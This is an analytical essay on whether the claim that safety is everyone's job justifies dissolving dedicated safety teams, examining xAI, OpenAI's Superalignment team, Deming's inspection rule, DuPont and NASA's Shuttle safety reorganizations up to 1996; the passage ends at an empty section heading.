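# "Safety is everyone's job" as a reason for dissolving dedicated safety teams

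## What the argument claims and what a reorganization can change

Companies and agencies that build or run dangerous technology usually employ some people whose main work is safety, either in a separate department with its own head or within the teams that design, operate or sell the product. Sometimes an organization breaks up the separate department and moves its staff into those teams, on the grounds that safety is everyone's job. Managers have given that reason in spaceflight, oil and software, and in the past few years AI companies have too.

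Elon Musk made a blunt version of this argument in February 2026. Half of the founders of his AI company, xAI, had left by then, as Nolan reported in *X-odus* (2026). A former employee had told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" there, a remark repeated in Futurism's *Safety Last*. The blogger thezvi posted some of the former employees' complaints on Twitter and recounts the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, and that the company didn't need a fake, powerless department to soothe outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team and make the safest car and the safest rocket.

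SpaceX is a poor example of a company without a dedicated safety team, because it has a build and flight reliability unit with its own head and staff. William Gerstenmaier, the unit's vice president, and his team provide "an independent assessment of launch risks", according to a biography that the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) published for its 2022 and 2023 forums. Under an earlier head, Hans Koenigsmann, the reliability teams also performed hazard analyses, according to AIAA's 2019 biography of him. Safety is not the unit's only work, since it also does quality engineering and process development.

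### A weak claim and a strong one

The line organization consists of the managers and teams who build, operate or sell the product and are responsible for its cost and schedule. A dedicated safety organization is a unit whose main task is safety, with its own head and staff. Integration means moving safety staff or safety duties into line, product or research teams.

Someone who says that safety is everyone's job may be making only the weak claim that everyone in the organization has safety duties. The strong claim is that a dedicated safety organization is therefore unnecessary or even harmful.

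Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, that everyone should try to behave safely. Even Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on several major accident investigations, agrees with it, though she calls making everyone responsible for safety "a well-meaning misunderstanding" in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She argues that somebody must also have the job of making sure people behave safely.

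The strong claim does not follow. Security, recruiting, documentation and cost control are also everyone's job in some sense, as thezvi pointed out in reply to Musk, and shared ownership does not remove the need for specialists. To conclude that a safety unit is unnecessary, one must also assume that line teams have the time and skill to do its work, that they will judge their own designs as strictly as an outsider would, and that no serious hazard will be missed because it falls outside every team's responsibilities. To conclude that the unit does harm, one must assume that its existence makes other people careless or likely to ignore warnings, and that this effect outweighs what the unit contributes. These are factual claims that may be true of one company and false of another, so a manager who relies on them should provide some evidence.

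### The case for integration

Safety staff who work inside a team hear of problems earlier and know the system better. Bryan O'Connor, a former Shuttle commander who became NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, learned this as a test pilot. For two years before the first American Harrier prototype flew, he worked with its engineers on the head-up display and the throttle to keep the pilot's workload manageable. In *Safety and Mission Assurance*, published in NASA's magazine ASK, he complained that NASA people tended to think of safety staff as "back-end folks". He wanted them on the design team from the beginning, so that they could answer a risky plan with "yes, if" and help meet the condition, instead of saying no and leaving.

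A separate safety department can also lose touch with daily operations without anyone intending it. David Woods, a researcher on safety in complex systems who advised the investigators of the Columbia Shuttle accident, describes the process in *How to design a safety organization* (2012). Line managers come to see the safety staff as an obstacle, because their questions stop progress. When the same managers ask for practical help, the safety staff have none to give, a problem Woods calls the "empty gun". The managers then keep them out of real decisions and busy with irrelevant counts. Woods warns that access to senior management does not solve this, since a group can have it and still know little about daily operations.

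The next argument is that the people whose decisions create a risk should be responsible for it. The manager who sets the schedule and spends the money is already deciding, at least implicitly, how much danger to accept. If another department answers for safety, she can treat the danger as that department's problem. Leveson reasoned similarly about companies and regulators in her testimony after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, which the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. She argued that those nearest the hazardous process should carry the primary responsibility because they can affect it most directly, with oversight above them.

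Finally, a separate safety department may let everybody else stop thinking about safety. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this case in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* (2024), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which researched how to control future AI systems. Ball argued that an internal watchdog creates an "us vs. them" feeling, and that engineers then discount even its legitimate warnings. He quoted the safety scholar Sidney Dekker, who worries that safety bureaucracies replace the ethical responsibility of operating staff with "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". Ball also noted that OpenAI had no "Supercapabilities" team, because making AI smarter was the purpose of the whole company, and suggested that safety should be no different.

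Ball's evidence is weaker than his account of the mechanism. He pointed to the Shuttle accidents, in which managers disregarded concerns that safety staff had raised. A reader replied in the comments at Hyperdimensional that this shows the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that an organization is safer without one. Ball also cited Deepwater Horizon as a case of safety staff too absorbed in regulatory compliance. But Leveson testified that she was surprised that the people in charge on the platforms seemed to have had no safety group to turn to for advice. In most other industries, she said, a safety engineer would have been stationed there and involved in every real-time decision that affected safety. Her testimony supports both having dedicated safety staff and placing them close to the work.

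Ball does not defend the strong claim in full either. He granted that "some centralized safety oversight is essential", and told his critics that he was not against having safety personnel. Another reader objected that Superalignment had been a research group, not a watchdog, so the usual complaints about safety bureaucracies hardly applied to it. The objection matters beyond OpenAI because a dedicated unit may do research, help engineers with their designs, or check other people's decisions. The advantages of sitting with the product team are much clearer for helping engineers than for checking decisions.

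### The case against

People who must deliver on time have a reason to find the product safe enough, even when they act in good faith. Woods argues that under pressure people give up work on long-term goals such as safety to meet immediate ones, and that the loss of margin is hard to see from inside. Extra spending on safety also matters most when the organization can least afford it. O'Connor wanted safety staff in the design team, but he also wanted them to keep "independent eyes" on it. He recalled mock dogfights in the late 1970s in which the first Navy F-14 pilot to meet a Harrier slowed down to turn more tightly and lost. The second and third pilots had watched him, but they tried the same tactic and lost too. They had assumed that they were better pilots and had not asked whether the tactic was at fault.

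A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives firmer evidence that a checker's position affects what they report. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. According to the evaluation organization 3ie, researchers changed the rules for half of a sample of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies recheck some of the readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution. The experiment studied outside auditors, not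 employees. It also changed several things together, so it does not isolate the effect of pay.

Another problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person who notices a hazard assumes that somebody else will deal with it. ISHN's *Saying everyone is responsible for safety is problematic*, an article in the occupational safety trade press, applies the idea to building sites, where a worker from another trade or subcontractor may also feel that he lacks the authority or expertise to speak up. The psychological experiments behind the idea mostly tested strangers in staged emergencies, and colleagues with assigned duties may well behave better. But a reorganization that takes an assigned duty away from a specific person makes the office more like those experiments.

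Integration can also leave an organization without an overall view of risk. The early American program to build intercontinental ballistic missiles is the closest thing to a direct test of the strong claim. Leveson writes that because safety was so important to the program, its managers in the early 1950s made it everyone's responsibility and assigned it to nobody in particular. Many incidents followed, especially at the interfaces between subsystems, and the program's engineers concluded that safety needed leadership and focus. One program working with a new and dangerous technology cannot settle the question for every industry. The failures at interfaces are still informative, because when two teams share an interface, it is easy for neither to take responsibility for it.

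The last objection is that nobody remains who can say no. A safety engineer who has joined a product team and wants to delay a release must oppose the manager who writes her appraisal. An anonymous former xAI employee, whom thezvi quotes from The Verge, said that engineers there pushed changes straight into the live product, for a long time without human review. One anonymous account is thin evidence about xAI, but it does describe what is left when everyone is responsible for safety and no one is assigned to check.

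### Five things that can change separately

People on both sides often talk as if an organization had to choose between a separate department and none. A reorganization can in fact change any of five things and leave the others alone:

1. Where safety staff sit: with the team whose work they examine, or elsewhere.
2. Whom they report to: who hires them, appraises them and decides on their promotion.
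3. Who pays them: whose budget covers their salaries, tools and tests, and who can cut it.
4. Who owns the requirements: who writes the safety rules for the product and who may grant an exception.
5. Who can stop the work: who has the formal power to halt a launch, an operation or a release.

Technical authority means owning the safety requirements and being the only person or body that may waive them. Stop authority is the formal power to halt the work. Independence is the degree to which a checker's reporting line, budget, career and information do not depend on the people whose work she checks.

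Most of the case for integration is about where safety staff sit. An engineer can work with a design team every day, learning its system and its concerns, while she reports to a safety director elsewhere who pays her from a separate budget. Line managers can be responsible for the risks of their decisions while another office sets the rules. The case against integration is mainly about the other four items. A company could therefore get much of what Ball wants by moving desks and giving line teams explicit safety duties, without changing who reports to whom. Some safety departments have the reverse arrangement, with their own floor and name but with money and promotions that depend on the executive whose launches they review.

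Woods holds that a safety organization must be independent, involved, informed and informative, and he acknowledges that these requirements conflict. Having a separate boss and budget makes safety staff easier to exclude from meetings, but attending every meeting leads them to adopt the team's assumptions. He would choose safety leaders outside the normal chain of command and fund them separately, but also involve them in everyday decisions by giving them ownership of technical standards, a say in waivers and a part in readiness reviews. He would also give them money to spend on helping line teams, so that they have something to offer besides objections. Leveson proposes a similar design, with safety work built into engineering and operations, technical decisions about safety made independently of cost and schedule, and a defined procedure for settling conflicts between the two.

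Ownership of the requirements is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it can change without anyone moving. In *Some Safety Lessons Learned*, a 2009 article in ASK, O'Connor describes how NASA divided this ownership after the loss of Columbia. A program's managers could seek relief from cost, schedule and performance targets within their own chain of command, but they needed the approval of an independent technical authority for relief from a technical requirement. If the same managers could have waived both, a safety engineer's objection would have been one more thing for them to weigh against the launch date.

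### Accountability without authority

The same article contains a formula that NASA staff still quote. Everyone at NASA is responsible for safety, O'Connor writes, but the degree of individual accountability varies:

accountability = responsibility × authority × capability

Responsibility here is a person's formal duty on a project, authority is the power to decide, and capability is relevant knowledge and experience. O'Connor gives no units and no way of measuring the three, so the formula is a rule of thumb. The multiplication is the substantive part, because it makes the result zero if any one factor is zero. If he had added the terms, a great deal of responsibility could make up for a lack of authority.

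Integration can fail because people lack authority or because they lack capability. Suppose responsibility, authority and capability are each scored from 0 to 1 for the decision to release a product, and the scores are multiplied. A test engineer who is fully responsible for safety (1) and knows the system well (0.9), but has no say over the release (0), scores 1 × 0 × 0.9 = 0. If her company announces that safety is everyone's job, it raises the responsibility score of a thousand people like her, but each still scores 0 because none of them has authority over the release. A product manager who inherits the duties of a disbanded safety unit without its expertise has full responsibility and full authority, but a capability of perhaps 0.2, so he scores 0.2.

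O'Connor himself says that none of the three factors is ever zero, so everyone has some accountability, at the very least for their own safety. That is reasonable for a technician who can step back from a live cable, but much less convincing for a decision such as a launch, where perhaps only two or three people have the power to refuse. Barth, Lilley and colleagues' *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (2020), a later NASA presentation, quotes the formula but takes the stricter position that people can share responsibility but not accountability, because being accountable means ultimately having to answer for what one did.

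Under the formula, a safety department with no power scores zero however many experts it employs. Musk complains about fake departments like this, and he is right that they mostly serve to reassure outsiders. But moving the experts into product teams does not raise their authority. They still score zero until someone gives them the sole power to waive a requirement or the power to stop a release.

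## Quality management and line responsibility before 1992

Factories once relied heavily on inspectors at the end of the production line to sort good products from bad. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming thought this was a poor way to achieve quality, and his book *Out of the Crisis* made the case to American companies in the 1980s. Time associates the book with the idea that responsibility for quality extends to managers, workers, suppliers and even customers. In the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, the last point ends, "The transformation is everybody's job." Deming meant the change in management that he was calling for, so the sentence gives everybody a part in that change but doesn't abolish anyone's post. Managers, including Daniel Goldin, who took charge of NASA in 1992, have nevertheless used Deming's name to justify removing checks.

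### Deming's objections to inspection

Deming wrote, as quoted by the Deming Institute, that "Inspection to improve quality is too late, ineffective, costly." It is too late because the fault is already in the product when the inspector sees it, and costly because the factory pays to make the faulty item, find the fault and repair it. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book, Deming adds that the pile of items awaiting repair tends to grow until the line runs short of parts, and people then use the faulty ones as they are. Inspectors also get bored and tired, and they disagree about what counts as a defect.

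W. Edwards Deming wanted production workers to control the process themselves. The abstract of *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) recommends a job description that requires the worker to achieve statistical control, meaning that results vary only within predictable limits. If those limits lie inside the specification, the factory no longer has to pay for mass inspection and rework.

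Adding inspectors can make inspection less reliable. Deming describes a critical part that needed five inspectors' signatures. The first inspector might examine it, but the others signed on the assumption that the first had. A printing company had every proof read 11 times and still received complaints about errors, because each reader relied on the other ten. Deming concluded that divided responsibility means nobody is responsible. The same can happen to a safety department whose approval is one more signature on a form.

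Deming did not think that telling workers to be careful would achieve much. He estimated that 94% of troubles belong to the system, which only management can change. One company he advised had hung up slogans urging everyone to do perfect work. He told its managers that workers saw these as a cruel joke, since they had to cope with defective materials and broken machines. He also criticized managers who set up a quality control department and then forgot about quality. The plant manager at the company with the slogans did not know whether his job was production or quality, and took the blame for both. In each case, Deming objected that senior managers had handed their own responsibility to a specialist department or to the workforce.

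### The all-or-none rule

Deming allowed exceptions for work in which mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable", a phrase quoted in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012), and somebody has to separate the good results from the bad. His examples were complex integrated circuits and the calculations of banks and insurance companies. For parts arriving at a factory, he gave a general rule based on comparing the cost of inspecting every part with the cost of inspecting none.

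Let *p* be the fraction of parts that are defective, *k₁* the cost of inspecting one part, and *k₂* the cost of repairing and retesting a finished product that fails because of a defective part. Let *k* be the cost of finding a good replacement. If the factory inspects everything, it pays *k₁* for each part and also has to replace a fraction *p* of them, so the average cost per part is *k₁ + pk*. If it inspects nothing, the average cost is *p(k₂ + k)*. The replacement cost *pk* appears in both expressions and cancels out. Inspection is therefore cheaper when *k₁* is less than *pk₂*, which means:

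inspect everything if *p > k₁/k₂*; inspect nothing if *p < k₁/k₂*

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the assumptions the rule depends on. The rule deals with one kind of part at a time. A defective part always makes the finished product fail its test, and a good part never does. The factory tests every finished product before it leaves and has replacement parts. The factory must also know the defect rate from past records, so even under a policy of no inspection it keeps examining some parts to check that the rate has not changed.

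Deming applied the rule to a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad circuit in an assembled unit cost 100 times as much. About 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad, well below the break-even rate of 1 in 100, so the tests were wasteful. With 60 circuits in a set, they added nearly $18 to its cost. At a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 1 in 2,000. The staff made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, so the bank should have checked them all.

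### Cheap parts and catastrophic failures

The same arithmetic gives different answers for a door latch and for a part that can destroy a spacecraft. Suppose that inspecting a latch costs 50 cents and replacing a bad one in the finished product costs $20. The break-even defect rate is 0.50/20, or 2.5%. If 1% of latches are bad, inspecting 10,000 of them costs $5,000 and avoids 100 replacements that would cost $2,000, so the factory should skip the inspection.

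Suppose that inspecting a spacecraft part costs $1,000 and that a defect would cause a loss of $3 billion. The break-even rate is 1,000/3,000,000,000, or about 3.3 in 10 million. If one part in 100,000 has such a defect, each uninspected part carries an expected loss of $30,000, 30 times the cost of inspecting it.

Deming says a person checking paperwork may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the $1,000 inspection catches only half the fatal defects, the break-even rate doubles, but only to about 7 in 10 million.

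It is also very hard to show that a defect rate is below such a threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is under 3.3 in 10 million, an engineer would need a record of about nine million parts without a single defect, which a program that builds a handful of vehicles will never have. Deming recommends a separate rule, from Joyce Orsini's dissertation, for factories that cannot predict the quality of what they receive. If a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory should inspect everything. In the spacecraft example, a defect costs three million times as much.

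The assumption about a final test also fails here. A television maker can switch on a set before shipping it, but only a flight tests a launch vehicle completely. Deming thought his theory could cover failures after delivery if the costs were known, but the loss of future customers was impossible to estimate. The same difficulty is far more serious with deaths. Counting these losses would raise *k₂* and make inspection worthwhile at even lower defect rates.

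Deming's rule therefore supports keeping checks on catastrophic failures. A manager who cites Deming to justify removing such a check would have to show either that the defect is almost impossible or that the check catches almost nothing. A check can be that ineffective, as the five signatures show, but that is a reason to try repairing it before abandoning it.

The rule does not specify who should do the checking, and a well-trained line team could do it. For critical work, however, Deming recommended that two people make the same calculation separately, without sharing methods or results, and that a machine compare their answers. He had found no other satisfactory way to verify such work. If each person makes an error once in 1,000 calculations, and the errors are unrelated, both will get the same calculation wrong about once in a million times. They would rarely make the same mistake,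 so even fewer errors would go undetected. The benefit disappears if the second person simply trusts the first. Deming's argument supports keeping the two people's information independent, but he doesn't address separate reporting lines or budgets.

His complaint about lateness also has less force against safety engineers who join a design team from the beginning, as O'Connor wanted.

### Line responsibility at DuPont

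The chemical company DuPont began in 1802 as a maker of black powder for the US government. Its managers are responsible for safety in their own operations, and people who want to integrate safety work often cite it as a model. In October 2003, after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, the House Science Committee heard from several organizations that NASA might learn from. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, these included the Navy's nuclear and submarine safety programs and DuPont, which sent Deborah Grubbe, its corporate director for safety and health.

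Grubbe (2003), in *Statement of Deborah L. Grubbe, P.E., DuPont before the House Science Committee*, described line management as accountable for safety. The chief executive considered himself the company's chief safety officer and expected to hear within 24 hours about any death or any injury that kept someone off work. Every manager and supervisor had the same role within their own organization, and Grubbe said they were "never relieved of their safety duties". Anyone could stop a job that seemed dangerous.

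DuPont made managers responsible for safety but did not leave them to judge their own performance. It also kept a central safety organization. Grubbe called it the "watchdog" on corporate policy and said it examined how well the company followed its own procedures. Its leader had no specific business or manufacturing role. The central staff developed improvements with safety leaders in the businesses, and the line organization put them into practice. DuPont audited compliance in several ways and sometimes brought in an outside consultant to evaluate the audits.

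Grubbe reported that more than 80% of DuPont's 367 sites had no lost-time injuries in 2002. This is a company's account of its own success, and it counts injuries to individual workers. A plant can go years without such an injury and still have a serious risk of an explosion. The figure also doesn't separate the managers' contribution from the watchdog's. The right to stop a job works best for dangers that a worker can see. A mechanic may notice a missing guard on a machine, but he is unlikely to know that an engineer miscalculated the strength of a tank.

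Grubbe's written statement does not mention whose budget paid for the watchdog. NASA and its auditors had argued about that point 13 years earlier.

### NASA's safety offices from 1958 to 1990

NASA's early approach to safety was close to full integration. Its engineers and contractors worked together on the safety of human spaceflight, and the agency usually treated safety, reliability and quality assurance as a single function. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a headquarters office for reliability and quality, funded by the human spaceflight program, existed briefly in the early 1960s but had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. For the next few years NASA had only a "loose federation" of risk assessment, which contractors and project offices ran at the three human spaceflight centers.

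In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee of senior advisers, to review NASA's safety work. Congress also required NASA to set up separate safety and reliability offices at headquarters and at the human spaceflight centers, and NASA's chief engineer took overall responsibility for safety. However, the new offices' funding remained tied to the programs they were supposed to oversee.

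The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the accident, criticized NASA's "silent safety program" and concluded that an effective safety organization could have acted to prevent the accident. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, for example, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. The commission called for a safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA. The office was to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from NASA's programs.

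NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986. *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had addressed or was addressing the intent of all 39 recommendations in the commission's report. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought that the office, under George Rodney, had made much progress toward providing "an essentially independent certification authority". The office's staff were among those who had to sign off on design reviews, test results and launch approval. But the panel warned that the office's success would depend on support from NASA's management and on having staff as skilled as those in the technical programs.

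GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the safety offices at NASA's field centers received over 90% of their budgets, about $124 million in all, from the offices whose projects they checked and from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At Marshall, the headquarters safety office supplied only $1.1 million of the safety office's $13.4 million for the year, and earmarked it for specific tasks.

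GAO found no case in which this arrangement had made a safety program less effective, but officials at the Johnson Space Center in Houston told it that the Space Station project office had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money. They kept a program they called "minimal" going with money from another headquarters office. The center's safety director wrote that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity", and said that every center except one favored central funding. Safety managers have an interest in a secure budget, so their agreement is not conclusive, but the shortfall at Johnson is what one would expect when a project funds its own safety oversight.

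The exception was the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. Its safety managers told GAO that they had no funding problems and did not feel less independent. They argued that project managers had the primary responsibility for safety, so it made sense for project money to pay for oversight.

NASA's leadership took a similar view when it rejected GAO's recommendation to move the money to the headquarters safety office. It argued that central funding could weaken program managers' sense of responsibility by encouraging them to defer safety decisions to that office. Under the existing system, safety staff had to justify their requests against competing needs, which NASA considered a healthy way to set priorities. It also said that central funding would require many more administrators.

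The first of these reasons is the most serious, and GAO accepted part of it. NASA planned to spend over $500 million on safety, reliability and quality that year, mostly to pay contractors to make their own products safe. GAO agreed that project managers should control that spending. It wanted to move only the money for checking that work, which was roughly a quarter of the total and 1% of NASA's research and development budget. Project managers would still have been responsible for safety and paid for most of the work, but they would no longer have decided how much to spend on oversight. GAO thought the agency's top management should make the trade-offs between a project's needs and its oversight.

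The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later overstated the 1990 report's criticism. The board attributed to GAO the conclusion that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but GAO had used those words to describe what the Rogers Commission found before the 1986 reforms. GAO considered the new structure adequate on paper and objected to how it was funded. NASA never centralized the funding, and the board found in 2003 that the problems of 1990 had persisted.

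## NASA's restructuring of Shuttle safety, 1992 to 1998

NASA began cutting the cost of the Shuttle in January 1991, less than three years after flights had resumed. It initially aimed for a modest reduction of about 3% a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the cuts to a perception that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission, and that the many layers of safety inspection before each flight had become bloated and costly.

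In 1992 a review of all NASA programs set a target for further Shuttle savings of about 8% a year. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any cost overrun on the International Space Station must come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. By early 1995 the Shuttle's planned spending over five years exceeded its likely budget by $2.5 billion.

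GAO (1995) found that the Shuttle's annual operating costs had fallen by 12.3% after inflation between 1992 and 1994, for the same number of flights. NASA had automated some processes and dropped unnecessary paperwork, but had not changed any hardware whose failure could injure someone or lose a mission. Four studies, two of them external, found no damage to safety from these early cuts. The General Research Corporation, which produced one of the studies, called the cuts a healthy "tightening up" but worried about the pace of future ones. GAO pointed out that nobody could measure Shuttle safety directly, so NASA could not easily know how much further it could cut, and much depended on how valuable its managers believed checking was.

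Daniel Goldin, an aerospace executive, became NASA's Administrator in April 1992. According to the Columbia board, he tried to apply several principles that he took from Deming: that headquarters should set strategy and leave the operating units to carry it out, that checks and balances were unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, and that the people who did the work should bear primary responsibility for its quality. However, Deming's own inspection rule favors keeping checks where a failure would be catastrophic.

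Goldin also wanted to move NASA's engineers from routine Shuttle work to the Space Station and eventually to Mars. His philosophy, ambitions and budget all gave him reasons to make the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the philosophy mattered by itself. He rejected the suggestion that he was trading safety for savings. In 1994 he told an audience at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that people always answered his requests for cuts by warning about Shuttle safety, and added, "I think that's a bunch of crap."

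### The Kraft report

In November 1994 Goldin asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, to lead an outside review of the Shuttle program. The review produced NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995), better known as the Kraft report. The team's charter was to examine the program's spending and recommend ways of operating that could significantly reduce costs. The preface adds the condition "while maintaining systems safety", but none of the team's four stated tasks was to assess how safe the Shuttle was or how well its safety staff worked.

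Of Kraft's five colleagues, three were former executives of Rockwell, Thiokol and United Space Boosters, which all had large Shuttle contracts. A fourth was a vice president of the General Research Corporation, whose favorable study had appeared the year before. People with such backgrounds know where a program wastes money, but they are unlikely to start out skeptical of contractors.

Kraft's team began by claiming that the Shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system" and was "about as safe as today's technology will provide". They pointed to more than 65 successful flights and noted that technicians replaced about 150 pieces of hardware between flights, although a typical mission had only 10 faults, most of them trivial. They concluded that NASA was still treating the Shuttle as an experimental vehicle. If it was mature, NASA could freeze the design and reduce testing and checks.

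Some of that maintenance may well have been wasteful, but it may also be why there were so few faults. Neither figure shows that the risk of losing a Shuttle was low. About 40 of the successful flights came after Challenger. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 50 on each flight, the probability of 40 successes in a row would still have been 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. GAO's *Need to Sustain Launch Risk Assessment Process Improvements* (1996) cites a contractor's median estimate of 1 in 145, which at seven flights a year means losing a Shuttle roughly every 20 years.

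In a three-paragraph section on the "safety environment", the team wrote that the staff for safety, reliability and quality assurance had grown after Challenger, as had oversight throughout the program. They said managers and engineers had become reluctant to make risky decisions for "fear of persecution". The team called the result a "safety shield" that people could hide behind to prevent necessary change. They thought the system "may make the vehicle less safe because of the lack of individual responsibility". They attributed the Shuttle's success instead to every worker having the astronauts' lives in mind.

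The argument by Kraft's team is close to the strong claim that a dedicated safety organization does harm. The mechanism is plausible, and Deming's example of a part with five signatures illustrates it. But the section's only evidence is an estimate from unnamed "recent studies" that safety and quality work might involve as many as 4,000 people and cost over $350 million. Kraft's team gave no example of a manager avoiding a decision, safety staff blocking a useful change, or a defect escaping because one inspector relied on another.

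The 4,000 people also had very different jobs. The report's appendices list only one contract devoted to safety and quality, at Johnson, which employed about 250 people and cost $20 million. Most of the others were presumably inspectors and quality staff working under other contracts. Cutting duplicate checks requires knowing how much of the money paid for NASA's own checks. GAO had worked out that figure in 1990, but Kraft's team did not give it.

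The team's schedule may explain why the evidence is thin. The team spent five days in December 1994 on briefings about the three human spaceflight centers, and three days in January mostly with contractors' chief executives or their representatives. According to the appendices, the team heard from Johnson's safety director and from the company that held the safety contract there. The schedule lists nobody from the headquarters safety office, the safety offices at the other two centers, or the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

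Kraft's team argued that a large safety organization does not necessarily ensure safety, and that layers of checks "tend to dilute responsibility and generate unnecessary work". It recommended that NASA give the contractor more responsibility and keep "only the necessary checks and balances", but didn't identify which checks were necessary. The executive summary recommends reducing the safety organization "without reducing safety", a condition that doesn't explain how to make the cuts. The team also wanted every level of the program to pursue cost-efficient operations "with the same vigor as safe and successful flights", although the program's official priorities were to fly safely, meet the schedule and reduce costs, in that order.

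Kraft's team valued some kinds of checks. In a section on management, they complained that field center directors could no longer easily provide the "customary checks and balances that were essential in previous programs". They trusted criticism from engineers who knew the hardware more than criticism from a separate safety organization. That preference is reasonable, and Woods's warning about safety staff who lose touch with operations supports it. But the team also regretted that NASA was becoming an agency that managed contracts, and then advised it to hand daily operations to one contractor. Engineers who no longer work on a vehicle will gradually lose the knowledge that makes their criticism useful.

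The team predicted that opponents would hide behind the "safety shield". In May 1995 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel responded, in comments that the Columbia board quotes, that assuming the Shuttle was mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The Panel wrote that the Shuttle might never be mature enough for its design to be frozen completely. It also called it "extremely callous" to treat people with honest reservations as members of a conspiracy. The Panel did not often raise alarms, and its *Annual Report* (1995), published two months earlier, had found no safety "show stoppers" at NASA.

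Kraft had already said that NASA could make the savings without affecting safe operation. NASA's leaders took his advice and in August invited bids for a prime contractor.

### Program management moves to Johnson

After Challenger, NASA moved management of the Shuttle program from Johnson to headquarters, because the managers of individual Shuttle projects had felt more accountable to their own centers than to the program. In early 1996 Goldin moved it back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who was running the program at headquarters and later wrote the accountability formula, objected.

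O'Connor was not opposed to cost cutting in general. In February 1995 he had briefed Goldin on a workforce review that concluded NASA could remove 5,900 people from the program without compromising safety. But he argued that the move would restore the flawed structure that had existed before the accident. The Columbia board reports that he told Goldin, "It is a safety issue," and saw no reason to give up an arrangement that had worked for ten years without a mishap. Goldin let him argue the case several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

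Goldin's new structure differed from the old one in that, as NASA officials told GAO, Johnson's director would have full authority over Shuttle money and work at every center and would report directly to the Administrator. This addressed the problem of divided loyalties, at least on paper.

The restructuring also gave the director of Johnson Space Center a great deal of power. He became responsible for the Shuttle program and would chair the flight readiness review, the meeting about two weeks before launch at which every organization certified that it was ready. An associate administrator at headquarters had previously chaired it. Johnson's safety office lost some independence because its director reported to the person now responsible for the program it was checking. The headquarters safety office provided some protection, since its head attended the review and could go directly to the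 Administrator.

### The Space Flight Operations Contract

In the mid-1990s NASA managed 86 Shuttle contracts with 56 companies. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two largest operations contractors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance to take over much of this work. NASA chose the company without a competition in November 1995 and signed the Space Flight Operations Contract with it on October 1, 1996. The contract was initially for six years, and a later extension brought its estimated value to $12.8 billion.

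United Space Alliance inspected and modified the orbiters, installed their engines, assembled the boosters and trained the astronauts. It also took over safety inspections and other duties that NASA employees had performed. NASA still owned the Shuttles, managed the overall safety process, audited the company's work and decided whether to launch.

The company had to pass a series of safety "gates" to earn any performance fee. The fee then depended on measures such as safety, punctual launches and successful landings. If the company reduced costs, NASA kept 65% of the savings and the company kept 35%.

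The gates might not be enough, because they can penalize an accident or a visible lapse but not a small increase in risk that nobody has measured. Suppose an inspection costs $10 million a year and reduces the chance of losing a $3 billion Shuttle by 1 in 1,000 on each flight. With seven flights a year, it prevents an expected annual loss of $21 million (7 × 0.001 × $3 billion), so it is worth keeping. But the company gains $3.5 million a year by dropping it, and in more than 99 years out of 100, that decision will cause no accident.

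The company had a strong reason to avoid accidents, because another one might have ended the program and most of the company's business. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned in its *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management of the Space Shuttle Program* (1996) that the rewards and penalties might lead the contractor to do things that neither side had anticipated.

According to the same review, NASA's safety staff did not report to its line managers, but United Space Alliance's did, as they had at the company that previously did the work. The Panel concluded that neither organization had become less independent. That is true of each one separately, but work was moving from NASA to the company, so people who answered to line managers would now do more of the checking.

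The savings were smaller than NASA had promised. In 1996 supporters of the contract predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, assuming that all Shuttle contracts would eventually move to United Space Alliance. Marshall and its contractors successfully resisted the move. The Columbia board cites an estimate of somewhat more than $1 billion in total savings over the first six years.

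### From oversight to insight

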